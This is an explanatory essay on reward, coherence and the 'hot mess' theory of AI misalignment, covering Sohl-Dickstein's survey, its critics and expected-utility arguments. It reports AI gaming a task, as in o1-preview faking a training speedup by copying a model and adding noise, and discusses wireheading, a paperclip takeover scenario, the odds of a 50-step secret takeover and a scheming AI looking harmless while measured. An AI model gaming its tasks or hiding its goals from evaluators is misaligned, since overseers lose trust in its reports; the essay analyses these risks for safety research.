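# Do Humans Optimise for Reward? The Hot Mess Theory of Misalignment and the Evidence on Incoherent Behaviour

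## What it means to optimise for reward and to behave coherently

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward signal that depends on how the action turned out, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever came before a good signal. Psychologists use the theory to model how people and other animals learn, and engineers use the same mathematics to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the large language models behind chatbots. An agent that learns from reward may not end up wanting reward, and a cleverer agent may not want it more single-mindedly. People are an obvious test case because they are clever and learn from reward.

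Suppose a woman renews her gym membership every January and stops going every February. Someone offers her a pill that would give her the same satisfaction as being fit without changing her body, and she refuses it because she wants to actually be fit.

Whether she pursues any single thing consistently is a separate question from whether she pursues reward, however badly. Her attendance record suggests that she is not consistent, and her refusal suggests that she is not after reward. A climber who trains every morning for ten years to reach one summit, and who would also refuse the pill, is consistent without being after reward. A drug user who throws away his supply every morning and buys more every night is badly inconsistent, yet reward may well be a large part of what he is chasing.

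### Reward and two ways of learning from it

Reward here means the signal that strengthens or weakens behaviour during learning, in a brain or in a trained model. In an AI system, it is usually a number that a program computes after an attempt, such as one point for a correct answer. The term does not mean money, pleasure or happiness, though reward may be related to the last two.

How the number changes behaviour depends on the learning rule. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates one such rule, temporal-difference learning, with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The mouse carries an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation. When situation s leads to situation s′ and a reward r, the rule computes a prediction error,

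δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s),

and adds it to V(s). (Practical versions add only a fraction of it.) Say the cheese gives r = 1 and the mouse expects nothing at the start, so that V(s) and V(s′) are both 0. Then δ = 1, and the sound acquires a value of 1. The next day δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The mouse eats the same cheese and learns nothing. De Font-Reaulx, citing work by Schultz, Dayan and Montague from 1997, takes the activity of the brain chemical dopamine to encode δ and not r. So even "the reward signal in the brain" is a slightly slippery phrase: the reward and the surprise about the reward are different quantities.

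Another distinction is more relevant to what agents want. Suppose a rat has found food at the left end of a T-shaped corridor every day for a month. Today it watches an experimenter carry the food to the right end.

A model-free learner repeats what earned reward before. A rat that learns this way has a stored value of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right. Seeing the food moved to the right changes neither value, so it still turns left. If each unrewarded left turn halves the value of turning left, that value drops to 0.5, then 0.25, but never reaches 0, so the rat finds the food only if it happens to turn right at random. A model-based learner predicts the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose, so it turns right on the first attempt. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) describe this kind of planning as a search through a tree of possible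 future states and actions for the path with the highest return. They credit reinforcement learning with explaining both habits and goal-directed behaviour in humans and other animals.

A model-free learner can therefore look self-defeating without having conflicting goals, because it acts on outdated value estimates. Model-based planning fixes this, but it doesn't determine what the planner values in the futures it searches. The planner might value the food or the signal that eating it triggers. If it values the signal, it would have a reason to skip the food if it could get the signal some other way.

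In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the usual achievement over the achievement without the reward. In his example, such an agent would choose to receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any, rather than eat the pizza and receive no reward. The agent need not contain an explicit representation of reward to qualify. The test has to be this demanding because almost any successfully trained agent collects plenty of reward, whatever its goals.

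Wireheading, the extreme case of optimising for reward, means stimulating or seizing the reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. A robot that earns points for putting rubbish in a bin would be wireheading if it left the rubbish where it was and pressed the button that awards the points.

Reward hacking is a looser term that people often confuse with optimising for reward. It means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend. Google DeepMind (2020) compared it to a student who copies the homework answers instead of learning the material. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two cases. In one, training reinforces the unwanted behaviour, as with a simulated boat that learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of racing. In the other, a model cheats on a task that somebody has just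 described to it. The essay's example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. After failing to speed up a training script, the model o1-preview copied an existing model and added random noise to simulate the training.

Neither case meets Turner's definition on its own. The student who copies wants the mark or wants to go to bed, and the teacher can't tell from the copying whether he would choose a reward signal over either. Turner draws the same distinction in a later essay, where he reserves "reward optimization" for increasing the signal for its own sake.

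### Four things called reward in people

A program learning a video game receives the score through a separate channel, but nothing supplies a score to a person or a wild animal. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox". The taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace is a sensory observation like any other, and the brain has to work out what it is worth. The claim that humans optimise for reward is therefore incomplete until we specify what serves as the score. The word "reward" is used for at least four different things.

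If "reward" means the learning signal, the claim is that people would give up their achievements to have the signal itself. De Font-Reaulx describes a version in which the signal is innate and comes from things like high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm, and everything else, such as a $20 note, gets its value from them. He objects that science and love would then be only means to more of the signal, and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button to get it. He also objects that people see compulsive phone scrolling as something gone wrong, and can resist it on reflection.

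He proposes that the signal is evidence about how valuable something is, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is, and that no one pursues the signal itself. An artificially produced signal would then resemble an optical illusion, which a person can discount once she knows its source. This is a philosophical interpretation, not an experimental finding, but it shows that a signal alone can train an agent without being what the agent aims at.

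If "reward" means *felt pleasure*, the claim that humans optimise for reward is psychological hedonism, the old doctrine that people do everything for the sake of enjoyment. Unlike pleasure, a learning signal need not be experienced. Wanting something can also differ from enjoying it. Juechems and Summerfield describe incentive salience theory, on which an animal may "like" sugar because it tastes good, but how much it "wants" the sugar also depends on how hungry it is. Animals approach food faster when hungry, and their speed adjusts at once to how full they are, whatever their earlier training. Turner suspects that pleasure and the brain's prediction error are different things. He also guesses that most people, unless really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If he is right, people could pass his test for reward optimisation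 when "reward" means pleasure but fail it when "reward" means the learning signal.

*Life satisfaction* is a judgement about how one's life is going, and it can be high in the middle of an unpleasant afternoon. The claim that people optimise for life satisfaction comes closest to the theory that Juechems and Summerfield favour. They propose that people have desired levels, or "setpoints", for matters such as financial stability, moral worth and physical health, as well as hunger and thirst, and that they act to close the largest gap between their current and desired levels. In their theory, wellbeing is balance among these goals. An agent that is both very hungry and very thirsty prefers one unit of food and one of water to two units of food. Once it has drunk enough, it stops caring about water. This behaviour is consistent, though an observer who recorded only the drinking might think otherwise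 after seeing the agent want water desperately at noon and ignore it at one o'clock.

*Biological fitness.* Evolutionary biologists can say that behaviour has evolved to maximise the propensity to leave offspring who carry one's genes. This describes the process that shaped a species and leaves open what its members are trying to do. Couples who use contraception, for example, are not pursuing their own fitness, although natural selection favoured fitness in their ancestors. Juechems and Summerfield object that the claim also doesn't specify how an animal could learn which of its actions raise its fitness.

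The woman refused the pill, which is evidence that she is not after a pleasant feeling. Whether it is also evidence that she is not after life satisfaction depends on whether the pill would have changed her considered judgement of her life. Her refusal is relevant to the learning signal only if the pill acts on that signal, and it is irrelevant to what natural selection favoured.

### Utility and preference consistency

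Economists and decision theorists usually describe consistency in terms of a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes such that the agent's choices maximise its expected value. If the woman's utility function gives 10 to being fit, 6 to being half fit and 0 to being unfit, then an even gamble between fit and unfit is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to her, so she will choose being half fit for certain, which is worth 6. The numbers describe her choices and need not correspond to anything she feels. The definition doesn't mention reward, and the top-ranked outcome could be her children's welfare or a complete set of stamps. Reward is an event during learning that changes the learner, which is one of Turner's reasons for refusing to treat it as a utility function.

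Preference consistency is the narrower property that an agent's choices do not contradict one another. The standard violation is a cycle. Suppose a man with a ticket for a city holiday prefers the seaside to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the seaside. He will pay £1 to swap the city for the mountains, another £1 to swap the mountains for the seaside, and a third to swap the seaside for the city. He then has the holiday he started with and £3 less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. No utility function can describe his preferences, because it would have to assign the seaside a higher number than the mountains, the mountains a higher number than the city, and the city a higher number than the seaside.

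From here on, coherence has the wider sense of how well an agent's behaviour as a whole fits the pursuit of one stable set of goals. The gym member might answer a questionnaire about fitness and leisure without contradicting herself, but her behaviour in February would still make her less coherent in this sense.

### Three things called coherence

Much of the argument about AI depends on the meaning of "coherence", a word writers have used for at least three properties. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked his survey respondents how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising "a single fixed utility function", how well it matched a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He presented these as one question in several phrasings, but each phrasing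 describes a different property.

*Fitting one goal* depends on how simply an observer can sum up the agent's purpose. A thermostat fits one goal very well, but a doctor who also gardens, raises two children and sings in a choir fits less well because no short description covers all of these activities.

*Not working against oneself* depends on whether the agent's activities spoil one another. The doctor may do well on this if the choir never meets during surgery hours. The gym member does badly even if fitness is the only thing she cares about, because she keeps paying for a plan that she keeps abandoning. Having many values is different from self-sabotage, so a respondent who marks an entity down for having many values tells us little about whether it undermines itself.

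*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently language models make the same error. It uses the statistical distinction between bias and variance. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning has bias, an error that repeats in the same direction. A scale that is right on average but gives different readings from day to day has variance, the part of an error that changes from attempt to attempt. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when all of the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it is inconsistent. Only the outcome counts, so a driver who reaches the same wrong address by a different road each day is making a consistent error.

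Sohl-Dickstein had already suggested the link in a footnote, reasoning that an AI with a firm wrong goal should show bias in its errors, while an AI that is a hot mess should show variance. This is sensible, but the measure can also be high or low for reasons unrelated to goals. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of the work by Hägele and colleagues, gives two counterexamples. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent, though it pursues no goal. A model with a bias of one millionth and a variance of one thousandth scores as almost entirely incoherent, though its total error is small, and the critic sees no reason to infer that such a model could not pursue a harmful goal. In reply, a member of the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency"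 as a more precise name.

The measure also requires a known right answer, because bias is the distance from a target. For example, we can't compute the gym member's error-incoherence without first deciding how she should spend her evenings. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

So we have to match evidence to the property it concerns. A model whose wrong answers scatter isn't necessarily vulnerable to a money pump. If a person's choices among snacks contain no cycles, she may still have no overarching goal. People might rank as less coherent than worms only because they have more interests.

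### The views in dispute

There are four main views on these questions, two about coherence and two about reward. Sohl-Dickstein holds that capability reduces coherence, so a very intelligent AI would be more likely to fail erratically than to pursue one wrong goal. The opposing view is that capability increases coherence. Grace (2021) defends a version of this view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that there is pressure on advanced AI towards "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". On reward, Turner holds that trained agents come to want the things that earned them reward, such as pizza or a tidy room, because reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. His opponents expect trained agents to pursue reward itself, and to do so more strictly the more capable they are. A view about coherence does not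 commit anyone to a view about reward, because an AI could pursue tidy rooms coherently or pursue reward incoherently.

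## The case that smarter agents are less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein sets out a familiar four-step argument that AI will lead to catastrophe, then disputes one of the steps. First, engineers build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans. Second, perhaps with the machines' help, they build others far more intelligent than any person or institution. Third, these machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal their training has given them. Fourth, if that goal differs even slightly from what humans value, the result is a disaster, because taking power from humans is a useful step towards almost any goal. In the standard example, a paperclip manufacturer asks an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows human governments and covers the Earth in paperclip factories.

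Sohl-Dickstein challenges the third step. The paperclip AI must be clever enough to overthrow a government, but it must also keep pursuing paperclips and not wreck its own factories in pursuit of something else. He calls this extra requirement "supercoherence" and defines it as behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He thinks most work on the risk assumes that a superintelligent machine would also be supercoherent. At least one of his critics rejects this description of the field and expects the first advanced AIs to be about as incoherent as people.

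### Why more intelligence might bring less coherence

His main reason for doubt is that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they constantly sabotage themselves. He adds that it isn't clear that smarter people behave more consistently than others.

He also notes that, in his experience, language models that did something unexpected were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own over their instructions. Their behaviour was incoherent and depended on small details such as the wording of the request or the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. An AI with a settled wrong goal should keep pursuing it when somebody rephrases a question. This was a fair observation in 2023, but it came from models much weaker than today's.

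He argues more generally that pursuing only one goal is an extremely strong constraint, because everything the system does has to serve that goal. He expects the constraint to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. A thermostat has almost nothing to coordinate, because it can only turn the heating on or off. But if any two of an agent's activities can conflict, an agent with 5 activities has 10 pairs to coordinate, and an agent with 100 has 4,950.

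In a 2026 blog post, the AI company Anthropic made a stronger version of this argument to explain Hägele and colleagues' experiments on AI models' errors. According to the post, the number of constraints needed to make a generic system progress steadily towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. A related claim is that goal-pursuing systems are vanishingly rare among all possible systems. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers this claim with a reply written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5, which argues that systems that produce grammatical English are vanishingly rare too, but engineers can build them because training is a directed search rather than a random draw.

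This reply is correct about rarity, but it leaves open whether training pushes systems towards a single goal, and Sohl-Dickstein had given reasons to think that it often doesn't. People use trained models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. A model that learned to predict the next word of a web page may end up booking flights, and it is unclear what objective, if any, its behaviour there optimises. In reinforcement learning there is usually no fixed objective even during training. The system often learns from data that older versions of itself collected. Often one model chooses actions while a second estimates how good they are, so each learns from a target that changes as the other learns. Developers therefore can't take coherence for granted. These reasons alone don't support Sohl-Dickstein's stronger claim that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent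 its behavior tends to be."

### The survey

To test the idea, he needed to measure intelligence and coherence. Neither has an agreed measure, so he collected people's judgements instead. He argued that the case for catastrophe relies on the same loose concepts, so informed opinion about them is at least relevant.

He recruited 14 scientists he knew. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them wrote lists: one of well-known machine learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people and one of human institutions such as companies, governments and charities. The lists gave him 60 entities to rank. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One of the five had also written the list of organisms, which is why there were 14 participants and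 not 15.)

The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" Sohl-Dickstein told them to judge capability and ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used its intelligence, so a brilliant person who procrastinates should still rank as brilliant. The second group received the three phrasings of coherence described earlier. He asked them to judge machine learning models by how they behave on tasks after training.

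To avoid steering the answers, he didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, let them choose the entities, and shuffled the starting order for each person. Nobody ranked the entities on both intelligence and coherence, so no one could make the two rankings fit a theory about how they are related.

He averaged each entity's positions in the rankings, so an organism that the five intelligence raters placed 10th, 12th, 9th, 14th and 10th would score 11. He then plotted average intelligence against average coherence. Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models, the more intelligent the intelligence raters thought an entity was, the less coherent the other raters tended to think it was.

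He reports the same trend for humans, but he published no separate chart of them, and one reader who isolated them in his data thought they gave the hypothesis little support. The list of people was a poor test because it ran only from about median intelligence upwards, and a trend is hard to see in such a narrow range. Its compiler had felt uncomfortable naming anyone unusually stupid. A wider range would have been useful, because comparing people with each other avoids many of the difficulties of comparing a person with an ant.

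Comparisons between categories are even less reliable. Machine learning models were rated far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution might explain this, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. Another possible explanation is that the raters didn't know how to compare such different things. At least one of them ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human, because organisations are made of humans. By one reader's count, only two of the five intelligence raters put GPT-3, a language model from 2020, above an oak tree.

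The bigger problem is that the coherence raters often produced very different lists, while the intelligence raters produced similar ones, even across categories. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend is larger than the standard errors, which estimate how far an average would move if he had asked a different handful of similar people. But he also says the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the coherence question measured. If one rater ranked singleness of purpose and another ranked freedom from self-sabotage, a crow's average position in their rankings would measure neither.

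He calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, and he lists ways to improve it. Participants could compare two entities at a time ("Is an ostrich or an ant smarter?"), and researchers could use their answers to calculate ratings like those of chess players. Researchers could vary the definition of coherence to see whether the trend depends on it. They could also replace opinion with measurement by finding what share of a scarce resource, such as an animal's time or a company's money, goes to activities with no direct link to survival or to the company's mission. They would still have to make awkward decisions, such as whether a lion cub's play is wasted time or practice for hunting, and whether a charity's fundraising counts as part of its mission.

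### What the raters may have been ranking

The survey drew many replies on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. One was that simple things look coherent because they are easy to describe. A ball rolling down a hill perfectly fits the goal of minimising its potential energy, but it cannot pursue that goal any other way. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water will not pull the lever however dry it gets, while a rat might well learn to. The rat is better at getting what it needs, but a rater could easily judge the oak more coherent, because a short description covers almost everything an oak does and only a little of what a rat does.

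The raters' responses to complexity could produce the whole result without any link between intelligence and self-sabotage. If the intelligence raters put complicated things near the top and the coherence raters put them near the bottom, the two rankings would run in opposite directions. Keeping the groups apart stops a rater from fitting one list to the other, but it doesn't stop both groups from responding to complexity. Sohl-Dickstein himself mentions a similar possibility, that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and we may just understand fewer of the crow's actions.

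The phrasing about self-undermining behaviour is less open to this objection than the other two, but the coherence raters gave one ranking for all three, so the ranking doesn't show how they would have judged self-undermining alone.

Capable agents also have more ways to go wrong. A thermostat that keeps heating a room with the window open can't do anything else, so we attribute the wasted heat to its limits. But we call a woman careless if she wastes the same heat by leaving the window open, because she could have closed it. One commenter suggested that an agent's best possible performance grows faster than its typical performance, because choosing well from many options is harder than choosing well from a few. Suppose the thermostat always achieves its best possible score of 1, while the woman usually scores 60 out of a possible 100. She falls much further short of her best but still scores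 sixty times as high as the thermostat.

Another suggestion was that intelligent things live in more varied environments, which call for more varied behaviour. But amoebae live nearly everywhere humans do, and in many places humans don't, such as the bottoms of ponds, so the variety seems to lie in what an agent can do rather than where it lives. On either account, the pattern in the rankings could be partly real. A more capable agent may well leave more of its potential unused, but that doesn't necessarily mean its goals conflict.

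The way entities were chosen for the lists could also make the smarter ones look less coherent. Suppose there are 400 companies, 100 of each possible kind: clever and orderly, clever and disorderly, dull and orderly, dull and disorderly. Cleverness and order are unrelated among all 400, because half of the clever companies are orderly and so are half of the dull ones. Now suppose that a company becomes famous if it is clever or orderly or both, so only the 100 dull and disorderly companies remain obscure. Half of the 200 clever companies that become famous are orderly, compared with all 100 of the dull ones. Anyone who studies only famous companies will therefore find that the clever ones are less orderly, even though cleverness doesn't make companies disorderly.

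Statisticians call this collider bias, which arises when two properties both affect whether something enters the sample. Sohl-Dickstein asked for a diverse list of institutions, but the ones that come to mind are mostly successful. He asked specifically for *well-known* people, so that list may have the same bias. This explanation is less convincing for the organisms, because an ant does not become familiar to us by being intelligent or coherent.

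Even a real trend among animals might not extend to AI. In a comment on Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that developers create AI very differently from how humans and animals came about. Sohl-Dickstein included machine learning models, which partly answers the objection, but these were models available in early 2023, and his raters judged some of them less intelligent than plants.

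The survey shows that a small group of scientists think of clever things as less coherent. Their view may reflect something true about clever things, but it is weak evidence that intelligence makes an agent undermine itself. Studies that directly record the choices of animals and people, which later sections examine, are better evidence.

### Whether incoherence lowers the danger

If all these objections fail and smarter agents really are less coherent, we should, according to Sohl-Dickstein, worry less about an AI that threatens humanity's survival because of a flaw in its goals. An incoherent AI could still do harm, which he compares to industrial accidents or misinformation.

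Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied on LessWrong with a parody in which an amoeba makes the same argument about humans. The amoebae have heard that humans might one day destroy them, for instance by using bleach to keep a food factory clean. The amoeba objects that this fear assumes a supercoherent human. It investigates and finds that humans, who change their goals and sabotage themselves, are far less coherent than amoebae. It concludes that humans pursuing a misaligned goal are unlikely to threaten amoebae, while somebody pours bleach down the sink.

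Gwern argues that the inference to safety depends on the obviously false premise that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. A person can smash a thermostat, however steadily it regulates the temperature. The raters placed the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet it passes laws that bind all of them. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post.

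It does refute the idea that incoherence is enough for safety. It also makes "industrial accidents" much less comforting, because most of the harm that humans do to amoebae is accidental. The severity of an accident depends on how powerful the agent is compared with whatever is in the way. Nobody set out to exterminate the dodo, but it died out within about a century of sailors reaching Mauritius.

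The parody is less convincing as an argument that an incoherent superintelligence would destroy us. Amoebae as a group are doing well, and they did not design humans, test them before release or keep the ability to switch them off. Sohl-Dickstein can accept that a powerful, incoherent AI is dangerous and still hold that its makers have a better chance of noticing the incoherence in time.

He also concedes much of the objection in his list of caveats. He writes that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises quickly enough, an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. The numbers below illustrate this, but they are invented because neither quantity has a unit.

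| Agent | Capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest and orderly | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Powerful and messy | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 700 |
| Powerful and hopeless | 1,000 | 0.009 | 9 | 991 |

The powerful, messy agent wastes most of its ability but still achieves over thirty times as much as the orderly one. The two would be equally effective only if the messy agent's coherent fraction fell to 0.009, which means wasting more than 99 per cent of its ability. In general, a loss of coherence cancels out a gain in capability only if coherence falls by at least the same factor as capability rises.

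The survey doesn't show whether coherence falls anywhere near that fast, because participants only ranked the entities. The entity in 40th place for coherence might be nearly as coherent as the one in 20th place, or a hundred times less coherent. Even if every ranking is accurate, we know at most the direction of the trend, but the inference to safety depends on how fast coherence falls. Sohl-Dickstein recognises this gap and says researchers should measure effective capability experimentally.

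The remainder in the last column also matters. It is 1 unit of ability for the orderly agent and 700 for the messy one. His formula treats this incoherent part of an agent's ability as lost, and some of it may be. But an agent working against itself is still acting, and some of its actions may damage whatever is nearby.

### Replacing intelligence with competence

One commenter on LessWrong proposed revising the classic arguments about AI risk by replacing "intelligence" with "general competence", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. The second of the four steps then becomes the claim that engineers will build machines far more *competent* than any person or institution. Even if the hot mess theory is true, it is no objection to this version, because the definition of competence already accounts for any loss of coherence.

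The repair also seems closer to what AI companies are trying to build. A firm choosing between a brilliant AI accountant that forgets half the invoices and a merely good one that finishes the books every month will buy the second. Developers who want customers must therefore improve intelligence multiplied by coherence, and an AI with too little coherence may fail in training before it reaches a customer. Sohl-Dickstein, however, asked his intelligence raters to disregard how effectively an entity used its abilities.

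Most tests of an AI system measure what it gets done, so its score already reflects failures caused by incoherence. If someone estimates from such tests that a future system could run a company, lowering that estimate because clever systems are incoherent would count the incoherence twice. The discount makes sense only if the estimate was of raw ability, and it is hard to say how anyone would measure an agent's raw ability separately from its difficulty in using that ability.

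But the substitution doesn't support every part of the classic argument, because it gives no reason to think that engineers will succeed in building such a machine or that its goals will be bad. It also reduces two properties to one number, and agents with the same number can be very different. An agent that devotes an effective capability of 300 to one project fits the paperclip story much better than one that divides it among twenty unrelated projects.

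How much unity the story needs is debatable. If the US Congress could achieve anything it voted for, it would still contradict itself about taxes and farming, but most members would probably agree to protect its powers and budget, since nearly all their projects depend on them. An agent can be muddled about its final goals and still be fairly consistent about keeping the means to achieve them. So the danger in the fourth step seems to require some coherence, perhaps about as much as a legislature has, but much less than supercoherence.

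### What a defender can still claim

The defender's simplest remaining argument is that incoherence makes an agent a bit less dangerous. A messy agent with an effective capability of 300 is less of a threat than a perfectly coherent one with 1,000. This is true, but it would reassure few people who worry about AI.

A better defence is that simple multiplication understates how much long plans depend on coherence. Suppose a secret takeover needs 50 steps in a row, and the AI has a 0.9 probability of staying on course at each step. Its probability of completing the plan is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. Such an AI might still cause plenty of accidents, since a single step can be enough to cause one. On this view, incoherence changes the kind of failure to expect, as Sohl-Dickstein claimed, but the failures can still do harm.

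This protection is fragile. If the AI can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, its reliability at each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and its chance of finishing all 50 steps rises to about 60 per cent. Customers want AI that can finish long projects, and a 50-step engineering project requires the same reliability as a 50-step conspiracy, so developers have a strong incentive to remove the weakness that this protection depends on.

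Sohl-Dickstein's other consolation is that incoherence is hard to miss. A supercoherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with human interests. A simply incoherent one would misbehave at every stage of its development, and its makers would know about it. If he is right, this is an advantage, because engineers can work on a fault they can see. But a visibly erratic system could also be pursuing a wrong goal. The critic notes in the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a scheming AI might look incoherent and friendly while somebody was measuring it.

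The defender can also argue that one kind of coherence does fall as agents become more capable. A commenter in the same discussion agrees with most of the survey's raters if "coherence" means how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. By that standard, Google was probably more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable now. A student who learns the theorems in a new textbook without connecting them to what she already knew gets better at mathematics, but her knowledge becomes less unified. An infant can do perhaps five things and organises them rather well around being fed and getting to sleep, whereas the same person as an adult might take up acrobatics, which is unconnected to anything else in her life.

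This seems the most plausible reading of the hot mess theory, and another participant suggested why the incoherence might last. Becoming more coherent takes effort, and a capable agent may gain more by spending that effort on its projects. A surgeon with a chaotic office could spend a month tidying it or operating. If she can find what she needs most of the time, operating is the better use of the month. The same participant speculated that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses of coherence, but admitted having no evidence for this.

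Neither of them thinks this is good news about AI. The commenter who thinks Google has become less coherent also expects that building human-level AI soon would be a historic tragedy. Incoherence may not make AI much safer for people, just as ants are not much safer next to a badly organised human than a well organised one if either wants to build a patio.

Sohl-Dickstein allows that the trend may stop at some level of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent agent might examine its own behaviour, dislike its incoherence and work to become more coherent. People may already be doing something similar when they found organisations with a clear mission. He suggests watching for this in AI systems. If their intelligence and coherence began to rise together, he would take it as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment had become more likely.

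## The case that capability makes agents more coherent

The man with cyclic holiday preferences paid £3 to end up where he started. People who expect advanced AI to be coherent think a cleverer man would have noticed the loss and removed its cause. Contradictions make an agent lose things it wants, so the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the fewer contradictions it should have. Writers on AI safety have made this argument since about 2007. They usually support it with a theorem, although the most persuasive version doesn't need one.

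Both sides tend to call an agent "coherent" if its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. This is a strict form of preference consistency, and an agent can have it without any purpose an observer would recognise.

### What the expected-utility theorem proves

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences are between lotteries, which are options that give each outcome with a known probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT), in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), states the axioms formally. In words, they are:

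- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes the seaside at least as much as the mountains, and the mountains at least as much as the city, likes the seaside at least as much as the city.
- Independence: mixing the same third thing into two options does not change which one the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a half chance of tea, with water otherwise, to a half chance of coffee, with water otherwise.
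- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If someone prefers £100 to £1 and £1 to death, she will give up a certain £1 for a gamble on £100 as long as the chance of death is small enough, and refuse if it is large enough. (This sounds reckless, but people cross roads to collect parcels.)

The utility numbers in the theorem come from the agent's choices. For the woman with the gym membership, we can set the utility of being fit at 10 and of being unfit at 0. We then offer her a choice between being half fit for certain and a gamble between fit and unfit, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of being fit is 0.6, being half fit has a utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If her choices satisfy the axioms, numbers found this way also predict her choices among more complicated gambles.

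So the theorem connects two descriptions of an agent. As Thornley points out, it contains nothing about money pumps or what happens to agents that break an axiom. It also doesn't specify which outcomes get the high numbers, or whether any real agent obeys the axioms.

Some other results that writers cite do concern guaranteed losses. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. He will pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and another 60p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. He spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and it shows that an agent's beliefs should obey the laws of probability. Thornley objects that it places no limits on the agent's preferences. Writers also cite the complete class theorem, which does link avoiding waste to maximising expected utility, but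 it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

### Money pumps and the reason to fix them

To get from the axioms to a prediction about AI, we need an argument that agents lose out by breaking them. Money pumps provide one for transitivity. The holidaymaker lost only £3 over three swaps, but his preferences did not change, so he would accept the same swaps again. If he had started with £100, he would have £1 left after 33 rounds.

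An agent with cyclic preferences can lose resources even when nobody exploits it. For example, a delivery robot with such preferences about three depots would drive between them until its battery ran out.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In a passage that Thornley quotes, he claims that a system can always represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), summarises the supposed consequence, which is that an AI with goals will want to be rational, so it will turn those goals into a utility function, maximise it and protect it from modification. The reasoning is that money, energy and time are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that can inspect and change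 itself has a reason to stop wasting them.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that many theorems support the same conclusion, that an agent that never gives up things it wants for nothing can be described as maximising expected utility. He has also argued that strong enough optimisation should remove any inconsistency that is easy to find, so people shouldn't expect to predict one in a much more capable agent. This last conclusion is fairly modest, because the agent could still have inconsistencies that people can't predict, just as a chess grandmaster makes errors that a beginner can't point to.

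It is less obvious that a loss gives an agent a reason to change its *preferences*. The holidaymaker could break his cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences, but his current desires give him no basis for choosing which one. He could also keep all three and refuse any swap that would take him back to a holiday he has already given up. Grace admits that it isn't clear whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. She guesses that such creatures often do, and people certainly try to resolve their conflicting desires.

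### Selection without the theorem

Grace describes two ways an agent might become more coherent without examining itself. The process that creates the agent can favour coherence because it selects for success, and coherent agents can outcompete incoherent ones.

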